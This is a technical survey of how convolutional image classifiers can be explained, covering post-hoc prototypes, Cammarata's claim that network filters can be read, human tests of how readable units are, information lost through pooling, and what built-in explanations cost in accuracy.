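Recent systems use multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, to write the explanations. *DeConvolve* (Meeradevi, Haritas and colleagues, 2025) first estimates how much each filter matters. It sets every feature map in a layer to zero except one, fills that one with a constant value, and records how much the class probability rises. A language model then describes the regions each filter focuses on, and the scores determine how much weight each description gets in the final text. The scores come from the network's own computation, but the words are the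 language model's interpretation of a highlighted picture. The scores are also the same for every photograph, so they can't show which filters decided a particular case. The researchers call the method post-hoc.

In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) try to tie the explanation more closely to the decision. Their system writes explanations for classifiers already trained on combined inputs such as images and text. It learns through interchange interventions, which replace some of the values inside a network with values recorded from a different input. If the swap changes the classifier's answer, the matching swap in the explaining model should change that model's answer in the same way. A model that only listed typical features of the label would not be expected to pass this test. The explanation is still post-hoc, but the training encourages it to reflect what happens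 inside the classifier.

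## The case that ordinary networks can already be read

CAuSE leaves a trained classifier as it is and adds a second model to explain it. Some researchers think explaining a standard network takes even less. ResNet-50's last step already divides every class score exactly among 2,048 channels and 49 positions. If people knew what each channel responds to, or how the network represents a typical gull, they could use that breakdown as an explanation without rebuilding the network.

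### One prototype per class

Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, prove that a standard network is already a kind of prototype network. By their definition, such a network compares the backbone's feature vectors with stored prototypes, then turns the similarities into class scores with a simple last operation. Let $\mathbf{h}_r$ be the feature vector at position $r$, out of $R$ positions, and let $\mathbf{c}_j$ be the linear head's weights for class $j$. Leaving out the constants, the score is

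$$s_j = \Big(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\mathbf{h}_r\Big)\cdot\mathbf{c}_j = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\big(\mathbf{h}_r\cdot\mathbf{c}_j\big).$$

This is the identity behind class activation maps, with a new interpretation. On the right-hand side, the network measures the similarity of every position to $\mathbf{c}_j$ with a scalar product and averages the results. The weights for "gull" therefore act as a prototype, and the network has one for each class.

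The theorem concerns only the form of the computation, so it would hold even with random weights. A prototype is useful to a reader only if it resembles the images it stands for, and Boubekki and Clemmensen found that these prototypes don't. They trained a ResNet-34 on handwritten digits, on STL10 (photographs in ten classes), and on the usual 200 bird species. The average cosine similarity between a class's weights and the pooled features of its own images was only about 0.5 on all three datasets.

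The reason is that training adjusts the weights to separate the classes, which doesn't require them to resemble any class. Suppose a network has two final channels, and that gulls give pooled features of (4, 1) and terns (1, 4). With weights of (1, −1) for "gull" and (−1, 1) for "tern", a gull scores 3 for its own species and −3 for the other. The network classifies both species correctly, yet the cosine between the gull weights and a gull's features is only 0.51. No photograph could match these weights exactly, because the ReLU leaves no negative features. Subtracting the average bird, (2.5, 2.5), from the gull gives (1.5, −1.5), which points the same way as the weights. The weights here therefore describe how a gull differs from the average bird, and a reader who wants to know how the network represents a gull needs the pooled features, (4, 1).

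A single prototype also can't represent both a gull in flight and a gull asleep on a post. In preliminary experiments, Boubekki and Clemmensen gave the network several outputs per class and merged them by taking their maximum or average, but one direction still came to dominate each class.

### Centroids instead of weights

An earlier method, KMEx, gets better prototypes from the same backbone. It freezes the backbone and clusters the pooled feature vectors of each class with k-means. K-means starts with a chosen number of points, assigns every vector to the nearest point, moves each point to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The final points, called centroids, become the prototypes, and a new image receives the class of the nearest one. The table gives average cosine similarities between prototypes and images.

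| Prototypes | Own class: digits | Own class: STL10 | Own class: birds | Other classes: digits | Other classes: STL10 | Other classes: birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the linear head | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.51 | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| One centroid per class | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Five centroids per class | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| ProtoPNet | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

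The centroids are much closer to their own classes than the weights are, and changing the classifier hardly affects accuracy. But the centroids are also closer to the other classes. In the invented example, the gull centroid (4, 1) has a cosine of 0.47 with a tern, because a description of one bird includes the features it shares with the other. The last row shows that a high cosine alone doesn't make a good prototype. ProtoPNet's vectors all point in nearly the same direction, and the model separates classes by distance.

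KMEx's centroids are a built-in explanation of its own decisions, but a post-hoc explanation of the original network, which never measures a distance to any centroid. Someone who wants to keep the original classifier gets a useful description of how its features are arranged, but the description doesn't show how the classifier chose between two similar species.

### Maps from several depths

KMEx compares whole images, so to explain parts of an image, Boubekki and Clemmensen cluster the feature vectors at individual positions in the final grid. They call this version B4, after the fourth and last stage of the backbone. For a new photograph, the program assigns each position to its closest prototype, which divides the picture into regions. It shows these regions in colour as an explanation map, together with the training patch closest to each prototype. It predicts the class whose prototypes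 were assigned the most positions.

Each position counts equally, so a cell containing the red spot on a gull's bill counts no more than a cell of sky. Because the program clusters each class separately, gulls and terns may each have a prototype for sky, and tiny differences in the sky could then affect the count.

The final grid is coarse, so a second version, B234, adds features from the two stages before it. In a ResNet-34, a photograph 224 pixels wide produces grids 28, 14 and 7 cells wide in the last three stages, with 128, 256 and 512 channels. The program enlarges the grids to a common size, rescales their values and joins them, so that each position has a vector of 896 numbers to compare with the prototypes. This makes the regions more detailed but the predictions less accurate, especially for birds. Part of the loss in accuracy may come from the rescaling, which divides each stage's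 features by its number of channels. That gives the earliest stage, whose features carry the least information about the class, the most influence on which prototype is closest.

A companion map shows how much each region mattered to the original linear head. For a position with features $\mathbf{h}$, the importance for class $j$ is

$$\text{att}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{c}_j) = \frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{c}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{c}_j\rVert^2}.$$

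This is a class activation map scaled so that features identical to the weights score 1, which makes values comparable between classes. To get a finer map, the program enlarges the coarse one and gives each region of the explanation map its average importance. The method needs no gradients, but averaging can hide evidence. If half of a region scores 2 and the other half −2, the whole region gets 0.

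Boubekki and Clemmensen conclude that the "perceived black-box nature of CNNs is not an inherent property". Their method makes it easier to see how a trained network groups images and parts of images. But it takes the features as given, and a reader still has to look at example patches and guess what the 512 final channels have in common there.

### The cat-and-car filter

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that the channels are readable too. His evidence comes from InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a 2014 network he has studied for years. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues traced how its filters, which they call "neurons", build on one another. They found a dog-head detector that combined eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car detector that combined wheels and windows.

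Researchers could not make sense of other filters. The most famous of these responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and in the last layer almost no filters were easy to interpret. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few filters uses the same ones for unrelated features. If so, cats and cars share a filter by accident, and researchers have to separate the features with a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, before they can study the network.

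In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now rejects that explanation for InceptionV1. He blames the architecture, which overloaded the late layers, and weak tools, which made those layers look even messier. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements that designers had since adopted to help deep layers learn. In the new version, he found 99–100% of the last layer's filters easy to interpret. When he retrained the original design, its late layers were still messy, so better tools can't account for the whole difference.

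He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The small networks had a single filter for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate filters for specific kinds. Under superposition, we would instead expect unrelated things to share filters when filters are scarce.

The Chinese technology site 雷峰网, in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), describes a more extreme version of this experiment. Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 filters to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were readable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten of the original filters that each detected curves at a particular angle. This is good evidence about an early layer, where most features are simple shapes that resemble one another. It is weaker evidence about late layers, where a network has to represent objects as different as cats, cars and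 cathedrals.

The same article describes how he reinterpreted the cat-and-car filter. Researchers had studied it with feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts a synthetic image until the filter responds as strongly as possible. ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur tended to appear in these images. Cammarata constrained the program so that its images activated the filter more as real photographs do. He also looked at what lowered the filter's value. By this account, the filter detects a V shape. It responds to the pointed face of a fox, a jet of flame, the front of a car and the spray from a fireboat. Round things such as balls and wheels lower its value.

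If he is right, the entry "channel 1,207 contributed 0.8" could become "a V shape contributed 0.8", which a person can check against the photograph. But the filter still gives a fox and a flame similar values, so later layers can't separate the two by this filter alone. The V shape also explains only a small part of why a network would output "tabby cat".

*Zoom In* gave a second example, in which information about cars seemed to spread into a group of dog filters. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network recovers the car information from that group, and that he knows of no other published circuit like it. According to 雷峰网, he found that these filters respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera, whether they are dogs or cars.

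Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a filter that responds to one thing comes to respond to related things during training. For example, a filter might start with yellow rapeseed flowers, extend to dogs in flower fields, and end up responding to broccoli. But a few plausible steps can link almost any two things, so such an explanation counts as evidence only if he can show that the filter went through those steps during training, or can predict the next one. He does report that he followed the least readable filters in the original InceptionV1 through training and that each came to respond to related things.

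Other work on the same network favours superposition. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to its early layers and split some mixed filters into cleaner features. Cammarata suspects that such features are products of the autoencoder, because he found they respond more broadly than the original filters. He calls his own view a working hypothesis and, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), accepts that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

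### What people can recognise

Larger tests with ordinary participants have had much less encouraging results. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. They picked 84 units at random from each network, where a unit is a single channel or its counterpart in a transformer. More than 1,900 people took part.

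In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two further images activated it more. With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. They would get the same score by recognising the pattern in 60% of trials and guessing in the rest.

ConvNeXt and the vision transformers scored lower than GoogLeNet, though most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million didn't help either. Synthetic images were less useful than photographs for every network.

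The 80% was also for the easiest version of the task, in which the two test images came from the extremes of the unit's responses. When Zimmermann and his colleagues used less extreme images with two networks, accuracy fell sharply, even for images at the 99th percentile. People who could recognise what activated a unit most strongly often couldn't predict its more ordinary responses. This is a problem for using the unit's label in an explanation, because most photographs produce ordinary responses.

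Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would have cost about $25,000, so in 2024 Zimmermann and others replaced the participants with a program. It measures how similar the test images look to the examples and predicts which test image a person would choose. Its scores correlated strongly with the human results. By this measure, more accurate networks tended to have less readable units, and the networks differed mainly in how many very unreadable units they had.

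Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, found a flaw in the task. If all the weakly activating images show monkeys, a participant can reject a test image because it shows a monkey, without knowing what the unit detects. They therefore chose weakly activating images from the same or similar categories as the strongly activating ones, though they admit this only partly solved the problem.

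They also questioned whether single filters were the right thing to test. They compared filters with directions, which are fixed combinations of filters. Suppose tyres produce the values (2, 1, 0) in three filters and fur produces (0, 1, 2). The middle filter responds equally to both, but the two directions keep them apart. To find such directions, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation. With the responses to many image patches as the rows of a matrix $A$, this method looks for

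$$A \approx ZD^{T}, \qquad Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0,$$

where each column of $D$ is a direction and $Z$ records how much of each direction a patch contains. For every filter in the test, they fitted ten directions to the 300 images that activated it most, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

| Network, with categories matched | Single filters | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
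| VGG-16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People recognised the directions more often than single filters in both networks, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. The directions affected the networks' decisions at least as much as the filters did. The two networks were about equally readable when judged by single filters, but the more accurate ResNet-50 was more readable when judged by directions. In the 2024 program, VGG-16 had scored slightly higher than ResNet-50, at 89.3% against 87.4%. Accurate networks may therefore have seemed less readable in that program partly because they spread their features over more filters.

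Colin and colleagues checked this with a score that is 1 for a direction consisting of one filter and 0 for a direction spread evenly over all of them. For a direction $\mathbf{d}$ in a layer with $p$ filters, it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p}-\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert_1/\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert_2}{\sqrt{p}-1},$$

where $\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the entries and $\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert_2$ the vector's length. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16. The difference is small but in the expected direction. These results are good news for anyone who hopes to read ordinary networks, but they count against Cammarata's view that the filters themselves are the units to read.

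### A test that could decide

Cammarata's 99% and Zimmermann's 80% measure different things. The 99% is the share of filters for which an expert found a clear description, and the 80% is the share of trials in which participants chose correctly. Cammarata's figure is also for the last layer, while Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units throughout each network. In GoogLeNet they sampled only from the ends of blocks, which may have affected its comparison with newer networks.

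The evidence conflicts most sharply over ConvNeXt, which was among the least readable networks in the human experiment, although 雷峰网 reports that Cammarata could interpret more than 99% of the filters in its last layer. His tools may be better. Zimmermann and colleagues allowed for this in 2023, when they wrote that their networks might already be interpretable and that nobody had found the right method of explanation. Cammarata may also have found patterns because he expected to find them. The drop on harder trials doesn't settle the question, because a filter that had extended from rapeseed to broccoli and a filter that mixed unrelated features would both produce it.

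A fair test would use randomly chosen filters from all layers of the original InceptionV1, Cammarata's retrained version, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt. Cammarata or his software would describe each filter before anyone selected the test images. Participants would then use either the description or the nine strongest photographs to predict which of two new images from the same category activated the filter more. The images would cover the whole range of responses. If the descriptions brought scores close to 100% for every network, the old tools were what made the filters hard to read. If the retrained InceptionV1 did much better than the original with the same tools, the architecture was also a cause. The test should also include directions. If they still beat single filters in the retrained network, some features remain spread across filters even there.

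A simpler experiment is enough to test the cat-and-car filter. If it detects a V shape, a folded napkin should activate it more than a round-faced cat does.

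## How much pooling hides

When a filter clearly detects a V shape, a reader still needs to know where in the picture the V was. Kelleher and Dobnik write that a network discards more of this location information with each pooling layer. The amount lost depends on the kind of pooling, and the channels retain some of the information.

### An answer from every cell

Global average pooling shrinks the data more than any other step in ResNet-50. Applying the linear head before pooling instead of after it gives the same scores. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, used this to get a separate prediction for each part of an image. The method, called a dense readout, applies a trained network's linear head to every cell of the final grid and records the top-scoring class in each. A class activation map shows the evidence for one chosen class, whereas a dense readout covers all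 1,000 at once, so it can show "garden spider" in one cell and "spider web" in the next.

The results are most striking for ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong. The table gives percentages for ResNet-50. For the ordinary photographs, its last row counts only cells that overlap the object.

| | Ordinary ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
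| Right class first for the whole image | 80.3 | 7.2 |
| Right class among the image's top five | 95.1 | 24.8 |
| Right class first in at least one cell | 94.3 | 38.9 |

Karjauv takes the gap between 7.2% and 38.9% as a sign that many of the failures arise when the network averages its evidence. But finding the right class in any of 49 cells is much easier than giving a single correct answer for the image. Even guessing at random among 1,000 classes in each cell would succeed nearly 5% of the time. In the earlier example with four positions, class A came first in one cell and class B in the other three, so this test would count a success whether the right answer was A or B.

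The way researchers built the collection also widens the gap. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes downloading photographs and deleting those that ResNet-50 classified correctly. Because this filter used only the averaged answer, a photograph could stay in the collection even if several cells had the right class. On ordinary photographs, giving the whole image five guesses works about as well as searching the grid.

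A cell can also be classified correctly without the network recognising the object. On ordinary photographs, the right class ranked first in only 33.7% of the cells that overlapped the object. When Karjauv covered the object, the right class still ranked first in at least one background cell in 28.7% of the photographs. Three other networks still predicted "basketball" somewhere in the background at least 96% of the time when the basketballs were covered, probably because of the players and the court.

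Li, Li and colleagues (2021) set a stricter test on ImageNet-A in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*. They used object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and classify each box, and counted only the class of the most confident box as the answer. A ResNet-50 classifier got 3.9% of the photographs right, and a detector built on ResNet-50 got 10.2%. The detector had also learned from boxes people had drawn, so its features differed from the classifier's.

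They also tested a more accurate convolutional network, EfficientNet-B7, with and without cropping. It was right on 38.1% of the photographs when it classified the whole picture, and on 45.7% when it classified 20 regions proposed by a detector and gave its most confident answer. Finding the object therefore helps a network that has to give a single answer, but the gain of 7.6 points is far smaller than the 32 points in Karjauv's table. Some of the gain may be unrelated to averaging, since cropping also enlarges the object and removes the clutter around it, which Li and colleagues consider an important cause of the failures.

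Karjauv's most convincing experiment used artificial pictures, each containing three to five geometric symbols and labelled with only one of them, chosen at random. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures predicted the label about 26% of the time, which is the best any network could do because the pictures don't show which symbol was chosen. But in the cells that overlapped a symbol, the top class matched a symbol in that cell 94% of the time. The network had learned to recognise the symbols separately, although training corrected only its averaged answer.

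### What max pooling discards

Max pooling inside the backbone is harder to undo, because its output doesn't include the maximum's position. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct photographs from the values inside a classifier. The reconstructions from higher layers had less detail, but even those from the class probabilities alone recovered a photograph's colours and rough contours.

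Zhang, Lee and Lee (2016), in *Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification*, tested whether the filters or the max pooling had lost those details. They gave the redrawing network the switches that Zeiler and Fergus had used, which record the position of each maximum. With the switches, the pictures redrawn from AlexNet looked almost perfect, even when the redrawing network started from the 1,000 class scores. The switches also brought out clear shapes in pictures from VGG-16's higher layers, which were otherwise blurry. They concluded that the features preserve nearly everything except the exact positions that max pooling discards.

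That conclusion goes too far, because the switches contain so much information. VGG-16's first pooling layer has 802,816 windows, and recording which of four positions held the maximum takes two bits per window, or about 1.6 million bits in total. The uncompressed photograph takes only 1.2 million. The redrawing network could therefore have taken much of the picture from the switches instead of the features. It is hard to see how else it could have drawn a nearly perfect picture from 1,000 class scores, when Dosovitskiy and Brox got only rough contours from the probabilities.

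The experiment shows that the discarded positions hold a lot of fine detail. An explanation may not need that detail, since the later layers produced the decision without it.

Max pooling also adds noise to post-hoc maps based on the gradient of the class score. For a window containing 9, 1, 2 and 3, the two kinds of pooling pass the gradient back like this:

$$\text{max: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \text{average: }\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

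Max pooling sends the whole gradient to one cell and nothing to its neighbours, which produces a checkerboard pattern. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured this noise layer by layer in a later version of ResNet-50 and found that it jumped at each step that shrank the grid. When they replaced max pooling and strided convolutions with average pooling, the noise fell sharply, though some remained. An untrained network had much the same pattern, so the noise comes from the design rather than from training. In VGG-16, max pooling with a stride of 1 produced less noise than with a stride of 2, so skipping positions is part of the cause.

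Filtering out the noise improved the maps. Muzellec and colleagues tested each map by adding pixels to a blank image in the order the map ranked them, then removing them from the photograph in the same order. The score is the average class probability during addition minus the average during removal. For ResNet-50, filtering raised the plain gradient map's score from 0.18 to 0.28. RISE, the perturbation method, scored 0.41 but is much slower. Pooling noise therefore explains some of the plain gradient's weakness, but probably not all of it.

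### Stripes in the weights

Networks may also learn to preserve some information about position before average pooling removes it. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) visualised the weights in the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, using colours to represent groups of input channels. They saw very uniform horizontal stripes. A striped filter's weights vary from top to bottom but are similar from left to right, so its response depends on which features are above others.

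A filter that spans neighboring cells could help by capturing their arrangement before pooling averages it away. Suppose one channel responds to sky and another to water, and the grid has only two cells, one above the other. With the sky on top, the sky channel is (1, 0) and the water channel is (0, 1). Turning the picture upside down swaps these values. Both channels average 0.5 in either case, so the linear head receives the same input for both pictures. A filter two cells tall could have a weight of 1 for sky in its upper cell and 1 for water in its lower cell. It would give 2 for the first picture and 0 for the second, and this difference would remain after averaging.

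Petrov and colleagues hypothesize that networks learn such filters to preserve spatial information that pooling would otherwise erase. When they trained networks on photographs turned by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical, so the stripes reflect how the photographs are arranged. They also removed global average pooling so that the last layers could treat each position differently, and the stripes disappeared from InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and a simplified network built for the study. AlexNet, which has no global average pooling, has no stripes either.

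VGG-19 is the exception, because its stripes turned with the photographs but remained when the researchers removed the pooling. They were also surprised that when the simplified network averaged each row but kept the rows separate, the stripes vanished from the last layer and appeared in the one before it. In both cases the final layers still received the vertical position, so stripes should not have been necessary to preserve it. The hypothesis is plausible for networks with global average pooling, but it can't be the whole explanation. These experiments show when stripes appear, but they don't measure how much the network's answers depend on them.

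### Position in the channels

In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) tested whether information about position can survive global average pooling. They placed a small photograph in one square of an otherwise black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to identify the square. Its last convolutional layer had one channel per square, and the average of each channel was the score for that square. With 49 squares, the network was right every time.

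It could do this because a channel can learn to respond only to things in, say, the top left corner. Averaging discards the position of the response, but a high average in that channel still indicates the top left. A filter uses the same weights everywhere, so it needs some clue to position in its input. Earlier research had found that the zeros that padding adds around the edge provide one, but other kinds of padding worked just as well in this test.

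As a control, Islam and colleagues trained a network that randomly shuffled the channel averages before the linear head, so the head had no information about which average came from which channel. This network picked the correct square out of 49 only 21.4% of the time.

Because a network trained to report positions may differ from an ordinary classifier, the researchers also tested a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They froze it and trained only a new last layer to identify the square. This also worked, so an ordinary classifier's channels contain information about position, though the classifier might not use it.

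They looked for signs that a network that labels street scenes pixel by pixel uses position information. They switched off the 500 channels, out of 2,048, that changed most when they mirrored the picture. The network's overlap score fell from 74.0% to 64.7%, compared with 70.5% when they switched off 500 random channels. But this task requires position, so the result may not apply to tasks that don't. Channels with large values also tend to change most when the picture changes, so some of the drop may come from the size of the values removed.

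For classification, the best evidence comes from Islam and colleagues, who trained a network to produce similar channel averages for two differently positioned crops of the same picture. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy stayed at 72.6%, while the share of pictures that kept the same answer after a shift of up to eight pixels rose from 70.1% to 85.6%. Position had evidently been affecting the ordinary network's answers without making them more accurate. On the full ImageNet collection, where the ordinary network was already much more stable, the share rose only from 89.5% to 90.2%.

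This matters for naming channels, because the label "beak" is incomplete if a channel responds to beaks only in the upper half of a picture. Petrov and colleagues suggest that channels might not need to keep track of spatial information if it had a more efficient route through the network. Pooling might therefore be one reason filters are hard to interpret, but none of these studies compared how readable channels are with and without it.

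### What a reader can undo

Average pooling before a linear head hides nothing from a reader who has the final grid, because the score can be divided exactly among the cells. A nonlinear head makes this exact division impossible. Karjauv trained one ResNet-18 with a linear head and another with a three-layer head. Their accuracy was similar, at 70.5% and 71.4%, but the right class ranked first in 52.8% of object cells with the linear head and only 16.3% with the three-layer head. Karjauv suggests that the larger head combines features that appear together only after averaging, such as a beak from one cell and a wing from another.

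To trace a response back through max pooling, a reader also needs the recorded switches.

Neither procedure explains how the backbone computed the vector in a given cell, as one of Karjauv's photographs shows. In a picture of a spider on its web, ResNet-50 labelled the cells on the web "spider web". When Karjauv covered the spider with a plain patch, some of those cells changed to "garden spider", although the web in them was unchanged. The patch caused this by altering the vectors of nearby cells through their wide receptive fields. When an image generator removed the spider and filled in the web, the cells stayed "spider web" until Karjauv added the plain patch, so the network was not simply treating the web as evidence of a spider. Karjauv could not say why the patch led to that particular class. The dense readout showed exactly which cells had changed but not why, though this is only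 one photograph.

Existing networks suggest that wide receptive fields and many nonlinear layers do more than pooling to make decisions hard to read. Springenberg and colleagues removed max pooling from their network, but this didn't make it any easier to trace. BagNets kept global average pooling, but their narrow receptive fields tie each piece of evidence to a known patch. The case that pooling hurts the network's own performance is stronger, because averaging can override a cell's correct answer and later layers can't use positions that pooling has discarded.

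### Separating pooling from depth

That comparison is loose, because the all-convolutional network still had strides and BagNets differ from it in many other ways. Muzellec and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by changing only the pooling and strides, but they measured gradient noise, which is only one of the things that make a network hard to read.

A better experiment would change pooling, receptive field and nonlinearity separately. It could use artificial pictures like Karjauv's, so that the researchers knew where every symbol was. They would train four networks:

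| Network | Does the grid shrink? | Receptive field | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | Wide | In every layer |
| Without shrinking | No | Wide | In every layer |
| Narrow | Yes | Narrow | In every layer |
| Nearly linear | Yes | Wide | In a few layers |

The second network needs a wide receptive field without strides, which dilation can provide by leaving gaps between the weights of each filter. With two layers of three-wide filters, spacing the second filter's weights two pixels apart widens the receptive field as much as a stride of 2 in the first layer would, without skipping any positions. The pictures would have to be small, because in a network the size of ResNet-50, keeping the grid at 224 × 224 instead of 7 × 7 would give the last stage 1,024 times as many positions to compute.

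All four networks would keep global average pooling and a linear head, whose effect a reader can already undo. The researchers could then use Brendel and Bethge's masking test to measure interactions between distant patches. The weaker these interactions are, the more accurately a reader can divide the score among locations in the image. Less accurate networks may show weaker interactions, so the researchers should compare the four at equal accuracy, if necessary by ending the better networks' training early.

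If the network without shrinking did much better than the ordinary one, that would mean pooling and strides cause much of the problem. The evidence so far suggests that the narrow and nearly linear networks would improve more than the network without shrinking.

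## What built-in explanation costs in accuracy

Comparing networks at equal accuracy helps researchers find out what makes them hard to read, but a hospital choosing a classifier needs to know how many more scans a self-explaining network would get wrong. Most self-explaining designs restrict the network, for instance by narrowing its receptive fields or forcing its decision through a list of concepts, and many people assume that such restrictions reduce accuracy.

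Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. (Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, also worked on ProtoPNet and concept whitening.)

### The argument from many good models

Her evidence came mainly from data tables whose columns people already understand. Three rules about age, sex and past offences did as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors, at predicting who would be arrested again in Broward County, Florida. According to INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, she was still making the case in April 2026. One of her examples was a credit-scoring competition whose organisers had wrongly assumed that readable models would be less accurate.

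The theory behind this concerns what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, the existence of many different models that are about equally good. *Interpretable Machine Learning* calls the collection of such models the Rashomon set. If $f^*$ is the best model in a family $\mathcal{F}$ and $L$ is the loss, the set is

$$R(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\}.$$

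When the loss is the error rate and $\epsilon$ is one percentage point, a best model that gets 10% of cases wrong gives a set containing every model with an error rate of 11% or less. A larger set is more likely to include a model that people can read. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues on these grounds that readable models should be the default for many high-stakes decisions.

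Breiman himself took the other side. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, quotes his view that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". A simple inequality supports him. If $\mathcal{F}_s$ contains only the readable models in $\mathcal{F}$, then

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_s} L(f) \;\ge\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} L(f).$$

Restricting a neural network can never lower the best loss it can achieve on the training data. But it may leave that loss unchanged, and training rarely finds the minimum anyway. A restriction can also improve accuracy on new images by making it harder for the network to memorise the training images. Only experiments can show how much a particular restriction affects accuracy.

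Rudin also limits her own argument. She traces the Rashomon effect to noise. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, so a complex model has little extra to learn from those records. A photograph of a chair, however, always contains a chair, and she counts computer vision among the problems without noise, where the effect may be weaker. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect an image classifier to explain itself without becoming less accurate. In 2018 Rudin claimed only that designers could build "some forms of interpretability" into vision models without losing accuracy.

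### The figures side by side

The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly. "Birds" means the usual collection of 200 species. One row comes from *This Looks Better than That* (Willard, Mokel and colleagues, 2024), a study of why some prototype networks are more accurate than others.

| Self-explaining network | Images and year | Its accuracy | Ordinary network | Difference | Source |
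|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 (best five guesses) | ImageNet, 2019 | 87.6 | 95.1 | −7.5 | Brendel and Bethge; Karjauv |
| Concept bottleneck, joint training | Birds, 2020 | 80.1 | 82.5 | −2.4 | Koh and colleagues |
| Concept bottleneck without hand labels | ImageNet, 2023 | 72 | 76 | −4 | Oikarinen and colleagues |
| B-cos ResNet-50, short training | ImageNet, 2023 | 75.9 | 76.1 | −0.2 | Böhle and colleagues |
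| B-cos ResNet-50, long training | ImageNet, 2023 | 79.5 | 80.9 | −1.4 | Böhle and colleagues |
| B-cos ConvNeXt-Tiny | ImageNet, 2023 | 77.5 | 82.5 | −5.0 | Böhle and colleagues |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-34 | Cropped birds, 2018 | 79.2 | 82.3 | −3.1 | Chen and colleagues |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-34 | Uncropped birds, 2024 | 72.4 | 76.0 | −3.6 | Willard and colleagues |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-34, retrained | Birds, 2026 | 66.4 | 79.1 | −12.7 | Boubekki and Clemmensen |
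| K-means head, ResNet-34 | Birds, 2026 | 78.6 | 79.1 | −0.5 | Boubekki and Clemmensen |
| SoftCAM ResNet-50, no penalties | Medical images, 2025 | same | same | 0 | Djoumessi and Berens |
| Feature-Align CNN | CIFAR-100, 2026 | 77.0 | 78.1 | −1.1 | Farvardin and Chapman |

The accuracy gap between BagNet and an ordinary network is overstated, because the ordinary network's figure comes from a ResNet-50 with better training than was usual in 2019. The interpretable CNN ties each filter to one object part. Zhang, Wu and Zhu did not include ResNets in their 2017 experiments with it, so their results can't show how much accuracy a ResNet would lose under this restriction.

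### Three results for ProtoPNet

In its designers' comparison, ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 was 3.1 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. The gap was 3.6 points on uncropped photographs and 12.7 points in the 2026 comparison. The designers' results also varied with the backbone, and the largest loss was 3.5 points, with a ResNet-152. With VGG-19, ProtoPNet was more accurate, scoring 78.0% against the ordinary network's 75.1%.

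Cropping is unlikely to explain the 2026 result, since it would affect the ordinary network too. That network scored 79.1%, which is between the scores of the ordinary networks in the other two comparisons.

Training is a more likely cause. Boubekki and Clemmensen's ProtoPNet correctly classified 99.4% of the bird photographs it had trained on but generalised poorly to others. On STL10, by contrast, it correctly classified only 74.2% of the training photographs, compared with 95.6% for the ordinary network. On handwritten digits, which are much easier, the two networks were equally accurate.

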